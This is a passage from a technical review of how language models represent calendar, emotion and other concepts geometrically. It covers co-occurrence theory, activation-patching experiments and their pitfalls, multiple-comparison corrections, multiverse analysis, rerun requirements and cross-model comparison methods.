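If the embeddings match M\* exactly, the last column contains their dot products after centering. Each season's vector has length √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and is at right angles to the vectors of the neighboring seasons and directly opposite that of the remaining season. The four words therefore form a square in calendar order, even if the text contains no statement that the seasons repeat.

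With twelve months, the table is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the same waves that PCA produces from any evenly spaced ring. Month m has coordinates proportional to

[a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), ...]

The first two coordinates trace the circle once a year, and the next two trace a circle twice a year. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. This makes a<sub>n</sub>, the size of the wave that repeats n times a year, approximately proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls off, in half-years. If σ were two months, the twice-yearly wave would be 0.62 times as large as the yearly one. In three dimensions, the circle would then bend up and down twice, like the rim of a saddle.

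The predicted shapes closely match embeddings from English Wikipedia. However, the researchers computed those embeddings by factorizing M\* rather than by running word2vec, so the match mainly confirms that real co-occurrences are nearly symmetric. The language model Gemma 2 2B provides a more independent test, and its representations of the months also form the predicted circle. "May" is out of place in the static embeddings because it is also a verb, but not in Gemma, where the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

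The exceptions also support the theory. The embeddings for historical years follow the predicted open curve except for kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so often that the symmetry breaks down. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, are unusually similar because the tokenizer splits years into separate digits.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

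The months still formed a circle in the correct order when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about which months appear together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. Deleting the sentences would have given −2, since the months would then never appear together. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

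The other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. With only 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings can't reproduce every entry of M\*, so they keep the large patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. The 144 edited entries are too few to change such a pattern much. The twelve months and just ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

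A model can therefore represent the order of the months without seeing two of them together and without reasoning about the calendar. For language models, though, the evidence is only a match in shape, because the editing experiment used static embeddings and nobody in this work retrained a language model on edited text.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from shifts in time to other symmetries. If a set of operations, such as rotations or reflections, leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the mathematical structure of that set determines which shapes the embeddings can take, and the text determines how large each shape is.

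For the months, the predicted and actual coordinates had an average cosine of 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The shuffled value is well above 0 because the comparison rotates each plane to get the best fit, which raises the cosine even when the labels are wrong.

A new case came from 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists can turn any major or minor chord into any other by transposing it or by turning it upside down, which swaps major and minor. Storan and colleagues averaged the entries of the chord matrix that would be equal if these operations left the matrix unchanged, and the averages explained 82% of the matrix's variation. For this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The predictions matched the embeddings with a cosine of 0.98.

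ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, gave 0.91, but here the researchers derived the prediction from similarities between the network's own activations instead of from chord counts. The result shows that ChordBERT's representations are symmetric, but not that the symmetry came from its training data.

They also reanalyzed an earlier report that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. In five of seven models, components that vary slowly across the sky came before those that vary faster, as expected for a sphere. Embeddings from four astronomy books placed the objects near their true positions in the sky, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the two sets of positions. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose books that serve as guides to the stars, so it is unclear how accurate the positions would be with ordinary text.

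### Circles as compressed correlations

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also traces the circle to co-occurrence, but explains differently why a network keeps it. The paper starts from superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Features then have to overlap, so reading one also picks up some of the others. The standard account of superposition doesn't predict circles of related words, because it treats this interference as noise that a network should minimize by keeping features as far apart as possible.

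Prieto and colleagues point out that interference helps when features occur together. A passage that mentions "December" is more likely to mention "Christmas", so some overlap between the vectors for the two words makes "Christmas" easier to reconstruct. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. When the autoencoder compressed the input to 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle.

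The next experiment varied the amount of compression, using twelve artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it mostly put them in opposite pairs and used a nonlinearity to remove the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared. In the network trained on Wikipedia, clusters of related words also weakened as the number of dimensions rose from 200 to 800, but they returned when training penalized large weights.

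The two theories agree about ordinary language models, which have far more features than dimensions, but differ when dimensions are plentiful. Word2vec has to match the co-occurrences, so the circle should remain however many dimensions it has. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it can do that without exploiting the correlations. Under the autoencoder theory, a circle therefore reflects the structure of the text and also shows that the network had too few dimensions or a reason to keep its weights small.

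### Emotions before the first layer

The emotion study has no comparable theory, but Hollowell's baseline measures how much of the geometry is present before any layer runs. It does this by averaging the fixed token embeddings over each story. The table compares this baseline with layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, the layer used in the replication. The raw figures are calculated without the step that removes directions found in neutral text.

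| Correlation with human ratings | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, first component | 0.48 (raw 0.38) | 0.72 (raw 0.68) |
| Arousal, second component | 0.18 (raw 0.28) | 0.67 (raw 0.62) |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in human ratings that each component accounts for. For valence, this share rises from 23% to 52%, so nearly half of the final value is already available in the embeddings. For arousal, it rises from 3% to 45%.

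Other parts of the geometry change less. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 at layer 31. Hollowell also compared the full tables of cosines between emotions. The table from the embeddings had a similarity of 0.882 to the one from layer 31, and the tables from the first twelve layers averaged 0.887. Those layers therefore do little to bring the overall arrangement closer to its form at layer 31.

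Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the comparison on six Gemma 2 models. Valence correlations rose from 0.48–0.51 in the embeddings to 0.71–0.78 in the later layers analyzed, and arousal correlations rose from 0.12–0.18 to 0.36–0.67. Both rose in every model, which makes a chance result less likely, although the models are closely related and all six comparisons use the same stories and 45 rated words.

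The valence baseline is less reliable in the four smaller models, which have 2 or 9 billion parameters. Without the removal step, its correlation in these models was between 0.03 and 0.07. The information about valence was probably still there, but the first component captured something else, such as word frequency. The claim that valence is present before the first layer therefore fairly describes all six models only after the removal step.

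These results support the claim that the layers strengthen the valence axis and make arousal a leading direction. Hollowell goes further and concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself". The baseline doesn't establish that, because it measures only how well arousal correlates with the second component. In some of Gemma's middle layers, that correlation was weak or negative while a mixture of two components still tracked arousal well. The same could be true of the token embeddings. A researcher could check by predicting arousal from all the embedding components at once and testing the predictions on emotions left out of the fit.

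Because the embeddings are trained, as in the place-name experiment, a high baseline means that much of what the model learned about valence can be recovered by looking up word embeddings and averaging them.

### Patching the days of the week

Researchers can't infer whether a model uses a shape from where the shape comes from. To test whether it does, they change the shape inside the running model and check whether the output changes as predicted. The usual method, activation patching, replaces part of an activation from one prompt with the corresponding part from another.

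In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this to questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions.

The researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to place the seven days at equal intervals on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to the point assigned to Thursday on that circle. They replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts, so only the point's two coordinates carried information about the day to the later layers.

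In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The researchers measured the effect as the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, where a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average for weekdays was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. A plane found separately with a sparse autoencoder gave −2.01. That plane also worked at layer 6 (−2.32), whereas the probe trained at layer 8 had no effect there (0.03), apparently because it had fitted some details specific to layer 8.

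This is strong evidence that later layers read the day from its position in the plane, but not that they add two days by moving two steps around the circle, because any arrangement of seven distinct positions could identify the day. GPT-2 also has circles of days and months, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about what guessing would give.

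In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months and found that it uses ordinary addition rather than moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from the month question into an addition problem made it answer 14.

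Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, patching from that question into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October," the correct sum is 30, because October is month 10.

Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. These neurons use circular representations, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. A circle for the answer month could not be reliably detected at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

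Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, so other models may calculate differently. Still, their result is consistent with the patching result, because the calendar circle can identify the month in the question even if the model does the arithmetic elsewhere.

### The space between Monday and Tuesday

A circle drawn through the points for the seven days of the week also suggests that the positions between them are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, and took this as evidence of a continuous representation of time.

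*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees on the weekday circle, where neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

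They then tested whether position on the circle affects the model's predictions, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. But moving it the same distance along the part of the early-to-late direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

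Moving around the circle at layer 2 also changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. At layer 28, the change was smoother, as in an earlier study by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues that also intervened late in the network. A smooth change this close to the output may only mean that the model is mixing the probabilities of two answers, so it is weaker evidence for a continuous concept than a smooth change in an early layer would be.

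### Counting characters

The best evidence that a model uses a curve comes from predicting when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the line has 42 characters and a limit of 50. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

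The researchers averaged activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages, and the points formed a twisting curve. The twist alone is weak evidence, because PCA would produce a similar one from any smooth sequence of 150 points.

The interventions are more convincing. Removing the leading components greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Removing the same number of random dimensions served as a control. The researchers also changed the apparent count directly, by subtracting the average activation for the real count and adding the average for another:

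new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for the chosen count

Inserting a count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is harder to explain as general damage, because the prediction depended on which count the researchers inserted.

The count also can't come straight from the token embeddings, because a token's embedding doesn't contain the length of the line before it. The layers have to add up the token lengths. Gurnee and colleagues traced this addition to several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, each of which contributes part of the curve.

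### How patching can create the effect it finds

An intervention can change a model's behavior through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the first and third neurons equal x and the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so the first has no effect on it.

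Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in information from x = 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the outputs are 1 and 5. The researcher patches only along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this projection to the activations for x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

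The network normally computes its output from the third neuron, which the patch didn't touch, even though the patch appears to have located exactly where the network stores x. The patched direction combines the first neuron, which varies but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is normally constant. Patching both neurons completely gives activations of (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

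The same thing can happen in real models. In a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the correct name, patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for that name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer component that contained the direction increased it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which discusses these figures, adds that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered valid also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location, so a larger effect is a warning sign but doesn't prove an illusion. The paper also notes a reply in which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

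Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching what remains. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. They also recommend checking how much activations normally vary along the remaining part. If they hardly vary, the model is unlikely to rely on it.

A change of equal size in a random direction tests a different explanation, that any change of that size would have altered the output. Gupta and colleagues included this control, using a random change as long as the movement along the circle. Matching only the number of dimensions, as in the line-length experiment, is less strict. Six random dimensions out of thousands usually contain very little of an activation, while six principal components may contain a lot, so removing the principal components may change the activation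 much more.

Comparing against random directions doesn't rule out the patching illusion, however. In the three-neuron network, patching along most directions would give the wrong output, so the misleading direction would stand out as a success. The size of the change wouldn't reveal the problem either, because patching along one direction never moves an activation farther than replacing all of it. A better control for damage is the difference between the activations for two unrelated texts, scaled to the same size as the change being tested, since this keeps to directions in which real activations vary. Ruling out the illusion still requires the checks that Makelov and colleagues propose.

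### Reflection or working material

On one view, inherited geometry only reflects the data. The month circle appears in static embeddings, which have no layers to compute with, and in GPT-2, which can't do month arithmetic. Llama can do this arithmetic, but it uses other circles for it. Feucht and colleagues describe such structures as artifacts of data statistics and note that little work has established that they affect behavior.

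Karkada and colleagues argue instead that these representations matter because the model later uses their shape. An inherited shape can be useful. Their theory explains why a simple linear probe can read a year or a location from a few components, and a later layer could do the same. The patching results for days also show that later layers read the positions on an inherited circle. But this supports a narrower claim than the plot suggests, because the order of the days around the circle may contribute nothing to the answer.

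Researchers could distinguish these views by training small models on text edited so that the circle doesn't form, then testing them on calendar questions. Editing only the sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" would still produce the circle. The researchers would have to disrupt the seasonal pattern across the vocabulary while keeping enough examples of the calendar for the models to learn the order of the months. If these models learned calendar arithmetic as quickly and accurately as models trained on the original text, the circle would be a by-product of the text. If they did worse, and restoring the circle in their activations improved their answers, that would be good evidence that the circle itself helps.

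## How many analyses were tried

A study of representation geometry usually reports one analysis, although the same activations could have been analyzed in hundreds of ways. If a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the best result, the evidence looks stronger than it is. The table lists the main choices in Hollowell's analysis of Gemma, with a reasonable alternative to each.

| Choice | Hollowell | Alternative |
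|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 of 46 | Another layer past the middle |
| Token positions | From the 50th token onward | All tokens |
| Pooling | Mean over the tokens | Maximum over the tokens |
| Centering | Subtract the mean of all 171 emotions | Subtract the mean of neutral texts |
| Confounds | Remove the main directions of neutral dialogue | Leave them in |
| Component | First for valence, second for arousal | A mixture of several |
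| Human ratings | Russell and Mehrabian | NRC-VAD |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |

Eight choices with two options each give 2⁸ = 256 possible analyses. Hollowell took most of the choices from the Claude study and fixed the layer in advance at layer 31, two-thirds of the way through the model. A later sweep of all 46 layers showed that picking the layer with the highest correlation would have raised the valence correlation from 0.72 to 0.75 (layer 34) and the arousal correlation from 0.67 to 0.74 (layer 38).

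### The best of 920 correlations

Suppose a researcher takes the first ten principal components at each of 46 layers and correlates them with two emotion ratings of 45 words. That makes 46 × 10 × 2 = 920 correlations. With 45 words, any correlation stronger than 0.29, positive or negative, has p < 0.05. If the components were unrelated to emotion, 5% of the correlations, or 46, would reach that threshold on average. If the 920 correlations were independent, about one would be stronger than 0.47.

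Gemma's averaged token embeddings correlated with valence at 0.48. This is good evidence as the result of a single planned test of the first component, but if it were the best of 920 tests, it would be about what chance produces. Gemma's correlation of 0.72 at layer 31 would be impressive in either case.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 920 tests, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.56 to count as significant. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to a single concept, uses this correction to combine a test across neurons with a test across concepts.

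The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 k/m

and accepts the first k results. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should then be false. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports 153 tests, 95 of them with p-values, and 63 of those 95 pass this procedure. A reader can therefore expect about three false results among the 63 at most. Nobody could work that out from a paper that listed only its successes.

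Bonferroni's correction is too strict here because neighboring layers largely repeat one another. In Gemma, the tables of cosines between emotions at layers 27 to 34 have an average similarity of 0.999 to the table at layer 31. The average number of false positives is still 46, but they come in groups because a chance correlation at layer 31 will usually also appear at layers 27 to 34. So a result that holds across eight adjacent layers is hardly better supported than a result at one. If all 46 layers were identical, there would be only 20 different tests, and the threshold would be about 0.44 instead of 0.56.

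A permutation test on the maximum gives the right threshold without an estimate of the number of independent tests. The researcher shuffles the ratings among the 45 words, keeping each word's valence and arousal ratings together, recomputes all 920 correlations and records only the strongest. After a few thousand shuffles, the researcher compares the strongest real correlation with these maxima, using the p-value formula from the tests on random networks. The same shuffle applies to every layer, so layers that resemble each other in the real data still do in the shuffled data.

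Hollowell shuffled the ratings 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as strong as either of the two in Gemma. The test covered only these two correlations, which was enough because Hollowell had planned to test them and had not found them by searching.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much a p-value can change when a test accounts for the choice of analysis. The paper used ablation, which means switching off parts of a network, to identify four important attention heads in Gemma 4 31B. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. But the result depends on the cutoff. The top 15 heads include only one of the four (p = 0.28), while the top 31 include all four (p = 0.0006). When the permutation test allowed for a free choice among three measures and three cutoffs, p rose to 0.0133, which is still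 significant but about ten times the first figure.

The shuffle also has to preserve anything that could produce the result for an uninteresting reason. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 most important heads for one task were also among the top 15 for another, twelve times as many as expected by chance. Important heads might be concentrated in the same few layers for any task, so the paper shuffled heads only within their own layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

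### Choosing and testing on the same data

Circular analysis means using the same data to select something, such as a layer or an axis, and to evaluate it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how this produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behavior in brain imaging. If a researcher picks the brain locations that correlate best with a personality test and then reports the correlation at those locations, it will be high even if the data are pure noise.

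In a less obvious case, Hollowell looked for the layer at which an emotion vector starts to point clearly to its own word in Gemma's vocabulary. Some families of emotions seemed to reach this point earlier than others, but Hollowell had derived the families from those same layers. The effect disappeared when the families were defined on other grounds.

Selecting an analysis by its results biases some conclusions more than others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared three ways of pooling tokens in Gemma 3 27B and chose the last token because only it cleanly separated the experimental conditions from their baselines. The reported effect sizes are therefore probably too large. But mean pooling ranks the four factors in the same order (script, wording, language, meaning), so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice.

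Fixing the layer in advance avoids the problem. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) planned to measure activations three-quarters of the way through each of three models, then checked four other depths. At the planned depth, the difference between prompts about attitudes and control prompts was −0.29 in Qwen and +0.17 in Gemma. Across all models and depths, 11 of the 15 estimates were zero. The paper concludes that the models share no common pattern. A researcher free to pick the model and depth could have reported an effect in either direction.

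The scoring rule also needs to be set before the results are seen. Hollowell tested whether vectors for 171 emotions respond to matching scenarios, using 12 scenarios. The planned rule required the correct emotion to rank first, and none of the 12 scenarios passed. After Hollowell centered the scores and accepted the correct emotion anywhere in the top 15, all 12 passed. This is very unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking would put the correct emotion in the top 15 less than 9% of the time for each scenario. But Hollowell introduced the new scoring after seeing the failure, and so reports the result as a clue for a future study, not as a finding.

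Research would be much poorer if nobody looked at the data before choosing an analysis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands. But the exploration can't also serve as the test. If there is no new data, cross-validation is the best substitute. The researcher sets a few emotions aside, makes every choice, including the layer, without them, then predicts their ratings, and repeats this until every emotion has been set aside once.

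### An arousal axis fitted to 27 emotions

Sun and colleagues did not do this. Their correlation of 0.87 for arousal in Llama comes from the same 27 emotions to which they had fitted the axis, and they report no test on held-out emotions. Their ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimize

|Zβ − y|² + λ|β|²

where Z holds the emotions' positions on the first k principal components, y holds the ratings, and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller. With k = 26 and λ close to zero, the regression would reproduce any 27 ratings almost perfectly, even random ones. The paper gives neither k nor λ, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.87 is overfitting.

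The ratings in this fit came from Llama, which Sun and colleagues had prompted to rate each emotion word using three different wordings. When they used human ratings instead, the correlation rose to 0.95. That result is not independent confirmation, because they had fitted new weights to the human ratings, so it has the same problem.

The test on single words, where the arousal correlation fell to 0.23, does use new data. The reported correlations come from the best layer for each scale, but choosing the best layer inflates them by almost nothing, because with 44,728 words chance correlations would have a standard deviation of only 0.005. The lack of context may explain part of the drop. Leaving out one emotion at a time would show how much of the drop is due to overfitting, and would need no new activations.

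The same study reports that the emotions form a circle in the plane of valence and arousal. It scores the circle by dividing the average distance from the center by the standard deviation of those distances. The three models score 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76, at layers 5, 6 and 24. Points scattered evenly over a filled disk would score about 2.83, so the score of 2.76 is no evidence of a ring. If Sun and colleagues chose these layers because they gave high scores, the other two are inflated.

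### Splitting up a disagreement

Jeong tried to measure how much each kind of choice matters. The study covers base and instruction-tuned versions of six small models: Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main method, which Jeong calls comprehension, each model reads short third-person passages about an emotion. In the alternative, generation, the model writes stories, and Jeong records activations from that text. Like Xing and colleagues, Jeong compares two analyses by rank-correlating their lists of distances between emotions.

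For comprehension, Jeong chooses the layer with the lowest average cosine between the emotion vectors. This rule is less informative than it looks, because after centering, 21 vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/20, the lowest possible value. The rule therefore favors layers where the vectors have similar lengths, whether or not the emotions are well separated.

Jeong split up the disagreement between analyses for two models, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

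| What differs between the two analyses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Method: comprehension or generation | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Precision within generation: 16 or 8 bits | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| 16-bit comprehension against 8-bit generation | 0.409 | 0.325 |

When Jeong applied the same comprehension method to every model, the instruction-tuned models other than Gemma agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.92. So changing the analysis of a single model altered the geometry far more than switching models did.

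Agreement was lowest, at about 0.02 to 0.03, when only the eight settings changed. The settings were the number of prompts, the number of samples, random or greedy decoding, text length, token position, layer, chat formatting and centering. Jeong changed all eight together, so the result doesn't show which of them matter.

The disagreement between the two sets of vectors may also reflect noise more than settings. Jeong describes one configuration as using a single prompt and a single sample, which would give one story per emotion. The other uses five prompts with ten samples each, but with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The ten samples for each prompt should therefore be identical, leaving five different stories per emotion. Vectors computed from so little text could disagree almost completely even with identical settings. Repeating each configuration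 with new prompts would show how much agreement to expect when only the stories change.

The rows of the table are not shares of a total. In Mistral, changing method and precision together left more agreement (0.409) than changing either one alone. Someone who compared two published studies and put the whole difference down to precision would think 8-bit numbers did less damage in Mistral than they did, and more in Llama. (Jeong's abstract has this the right way around, but a later passage treats the higher correlation as greater disagreement.)

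### Why precision mattered in one study and not the other

Hollowell found that numerical precision had almost no effect on the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell compared bfloat16, a 16-bit format, with the more exact 32-bit format, using 40 stories for each of the 171 emotions. The lowest cosine between the two versions of any emotion's vector was 0.9998, an angle of about one degree. Changing the hardware had an effect of similar size.

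Jeong's 8-bit format is coarser, which explains part of the contrast, but the difference in texts probably matters more. Hollowell gave both versions of Gemma the same finished stories, whereas in Jeong's generation runs each version of the model wrote its own. A tiny rounding difference can change which word is most probable, and then the rest of the story changes too. Jeong's precision effect may therefore come largely from the different stories. Running the 8-bit model on the stories the 16-bit model wrote would separate the effect of precision from the effect of the text.

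Precision can also limit the other choices. Another 16-bit format, float16, produced invalid values at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, probably because it can't store numbers above 65,504. Hollowell used bfloat16, which has a much wider range. Jeong used float16, and the base version of Gemma 3 1B gave invalid values from about layer 12 of 26 onward, so the layer-selection rule was limited to the first half of the model.

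### Reporting every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. They often plot these as a specification curve, which orders the results by size and marks the choices behind each one underneath. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does this for 960 versions of a social science analysis that differ in the machine learning method, the statistical test and other decisions.

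Hollowell's checks on the arousal correlation changed one choice at a time, either skipping confound removal or switching to one of two other sets of human ratings. A small multiverse analysis would run every combination of these options at each layer from 27 to 40, giving 14 × 2 × 3 = 84 correlations. It might show, for example, that skipping confound removal affects the correlation only slightly with one set of ratings but a lot with another.

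The largest multiverse in this area concerns circuits, the subsets of a network's connections that are supposed to carry out a task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. Mahale planned the analysis in advance and varied seven choices, taking all the options from published code. A fixed rule turned each resulting circuit into a short statement, such as "the behavior depends on a few connections in late layers."

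Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behavior is in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers. Some of these differences are only about the size of the circuit. But among circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still led to different statements about the layers. The random seed made almost no difference, so a study that varied only the seed would have found the result very stable.

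Mahale's results also show how a multiverse analysis can mislead. The real circuits at first looked less stable than random circuits with the same range of sizes, which disagreed in 68% of pairs. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every part of the network and all lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed in 27% of pairs and the random ones in 42%. One of the four evaluation metrics also accounted for 52% of the surviving combinations, because the others more often yielded no circuit. The study covers only one small model and one task.

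The combinations in a multiverse are not a random sample. Finding that 80 of 84 correlations are positive doesn't give the claim a 95% chance of being true, because all 84 use the same words and stories. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual summaries discard this dependence between results. A permutation test can account for it if the researcher shuffles the ratings, recomputes all 84 correlations after each shuffle, and compares the real median with the medians from the shuffled data.

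Researchers also have to decide which analysis choices are defensible. Including many poor options can hide a real effect, while a false effect can go undetected if a good option is left out. If every combination shares a flaw, such as stories in which desperate characters always speak in short sentences, that flaw will make the results agree.

### What a rerun needs

To try the alternative analyses, other researchers need the exact texts, word list, prompts, code, random seeds, and software and model versions. They need the model's version as well as its name because versions can be mixed up. Jeong's first extraction paired the Mistral 7B version 0.1 base model with the version 0.3 instruction-tuned model, and Jeong had to redo it with matching versions.

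Software defaults also matter. Hollowell projected emotion vectors onto Gemma's vocabulary with a library that merges a normalization step into the output weights by default, so the same line of code computes something different depending on how the model was loaded. In Mahale's study, one of the seven published search methods crashed every time on the task its own library uses as the standard example.

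Hollowell's release is unusually complete. It includes the emotion vectors for all 46 layers, the neutral dialogues, the analysis scripts and the full instructions for generating the stories. Licenses prevented Hollowell from sharing a collection of 47,274 other documents, so the release provides the program that assembles them and a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so anyone who rebuilds the collection can check whether it matches the original. But Hollowell did not record which versions of the source datasets the program used. If those datasets have changed, the hash will reveal the mismatch but won't help anyone fix it.

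Hollowell also gave the released files to the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and told it to try to refute each headline number by recomputing it. Every number that could be recomputed from the files matched. This is a good check on the calculations that start from the vectors, but it can't detect a mistake in how the stories were turned into vectors.

The most important omission is the 205,200 stories. Hollowell released the recipe instead because of their volume, but using it again would produce different stories. Without the originals, nobody else can resample them, look for differences in style between emotions or repeat the token-embedding baseline exactly. At 1,000 characters each, they would take up about 200 megabytes, less than the released vectors.

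## Comparing geometry across models

Anyone who repeats a study on a new model has to compare two sets of vectors with unrelated coordinates. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates and Gemma 2 27B's have 4,608. Even when two models have the same number of coordinates, the hundredth coordinate of one doesn't correspond to the hundredth coordinate of the other.

Suppose a second model arranges the three invented emotions exactly as the first does, but turned by 90 degrees.

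| Emotion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| joyful | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) |
| calm | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| gloomy | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The cosine between the two models' "joyful" vectors is 0, and so is the cosine for each of the other emotions. A researcher who compared the vectors directly would find no similarity between the models, even though their geometry is identical.

### Three methods of comparison

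Xing and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, as did Jeong. This method correlates the distances or cosines between concepts in one model with those in the other. A quarter turn changes none of these distances or cosines, so the correlation here is 1.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Let K be the table of dot products between all pairs of items in model A, after subtracting the mean vector, and let L be the same table for model B. Then

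CKA = (sum of K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub>) / √(sum of K<sub>ij</sub>² × sum of L<sub>ij</sub>²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. The sums include the diagonal, where i = j and each entry is the squared length of a vector.

A third method is to fit a linear map from model A's vectors to model B's using some of the concepts, then check where it puts the rest. With more dimensions than concepts, a flexible map can fit any training pairs perfectly, so only the held-out concepts count as evidence. In the example, a map fitted to joyful and calm would send gloomy to exactly the right point for any two models, because each model's centered vectors add up to zero. Gloomy is therefore minus the sum of the other two, and a linear map that fits those two exactly must also fit gloomy. To avoid this, a researcher who holds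 out a single concept has to recompute the mean without it. The shared mean hardly matters when the researcher holds out 34 of 171 emotions, because the remaining vectors then determine only the sum of those 34.

### Why unrelated vectors can score 0.96

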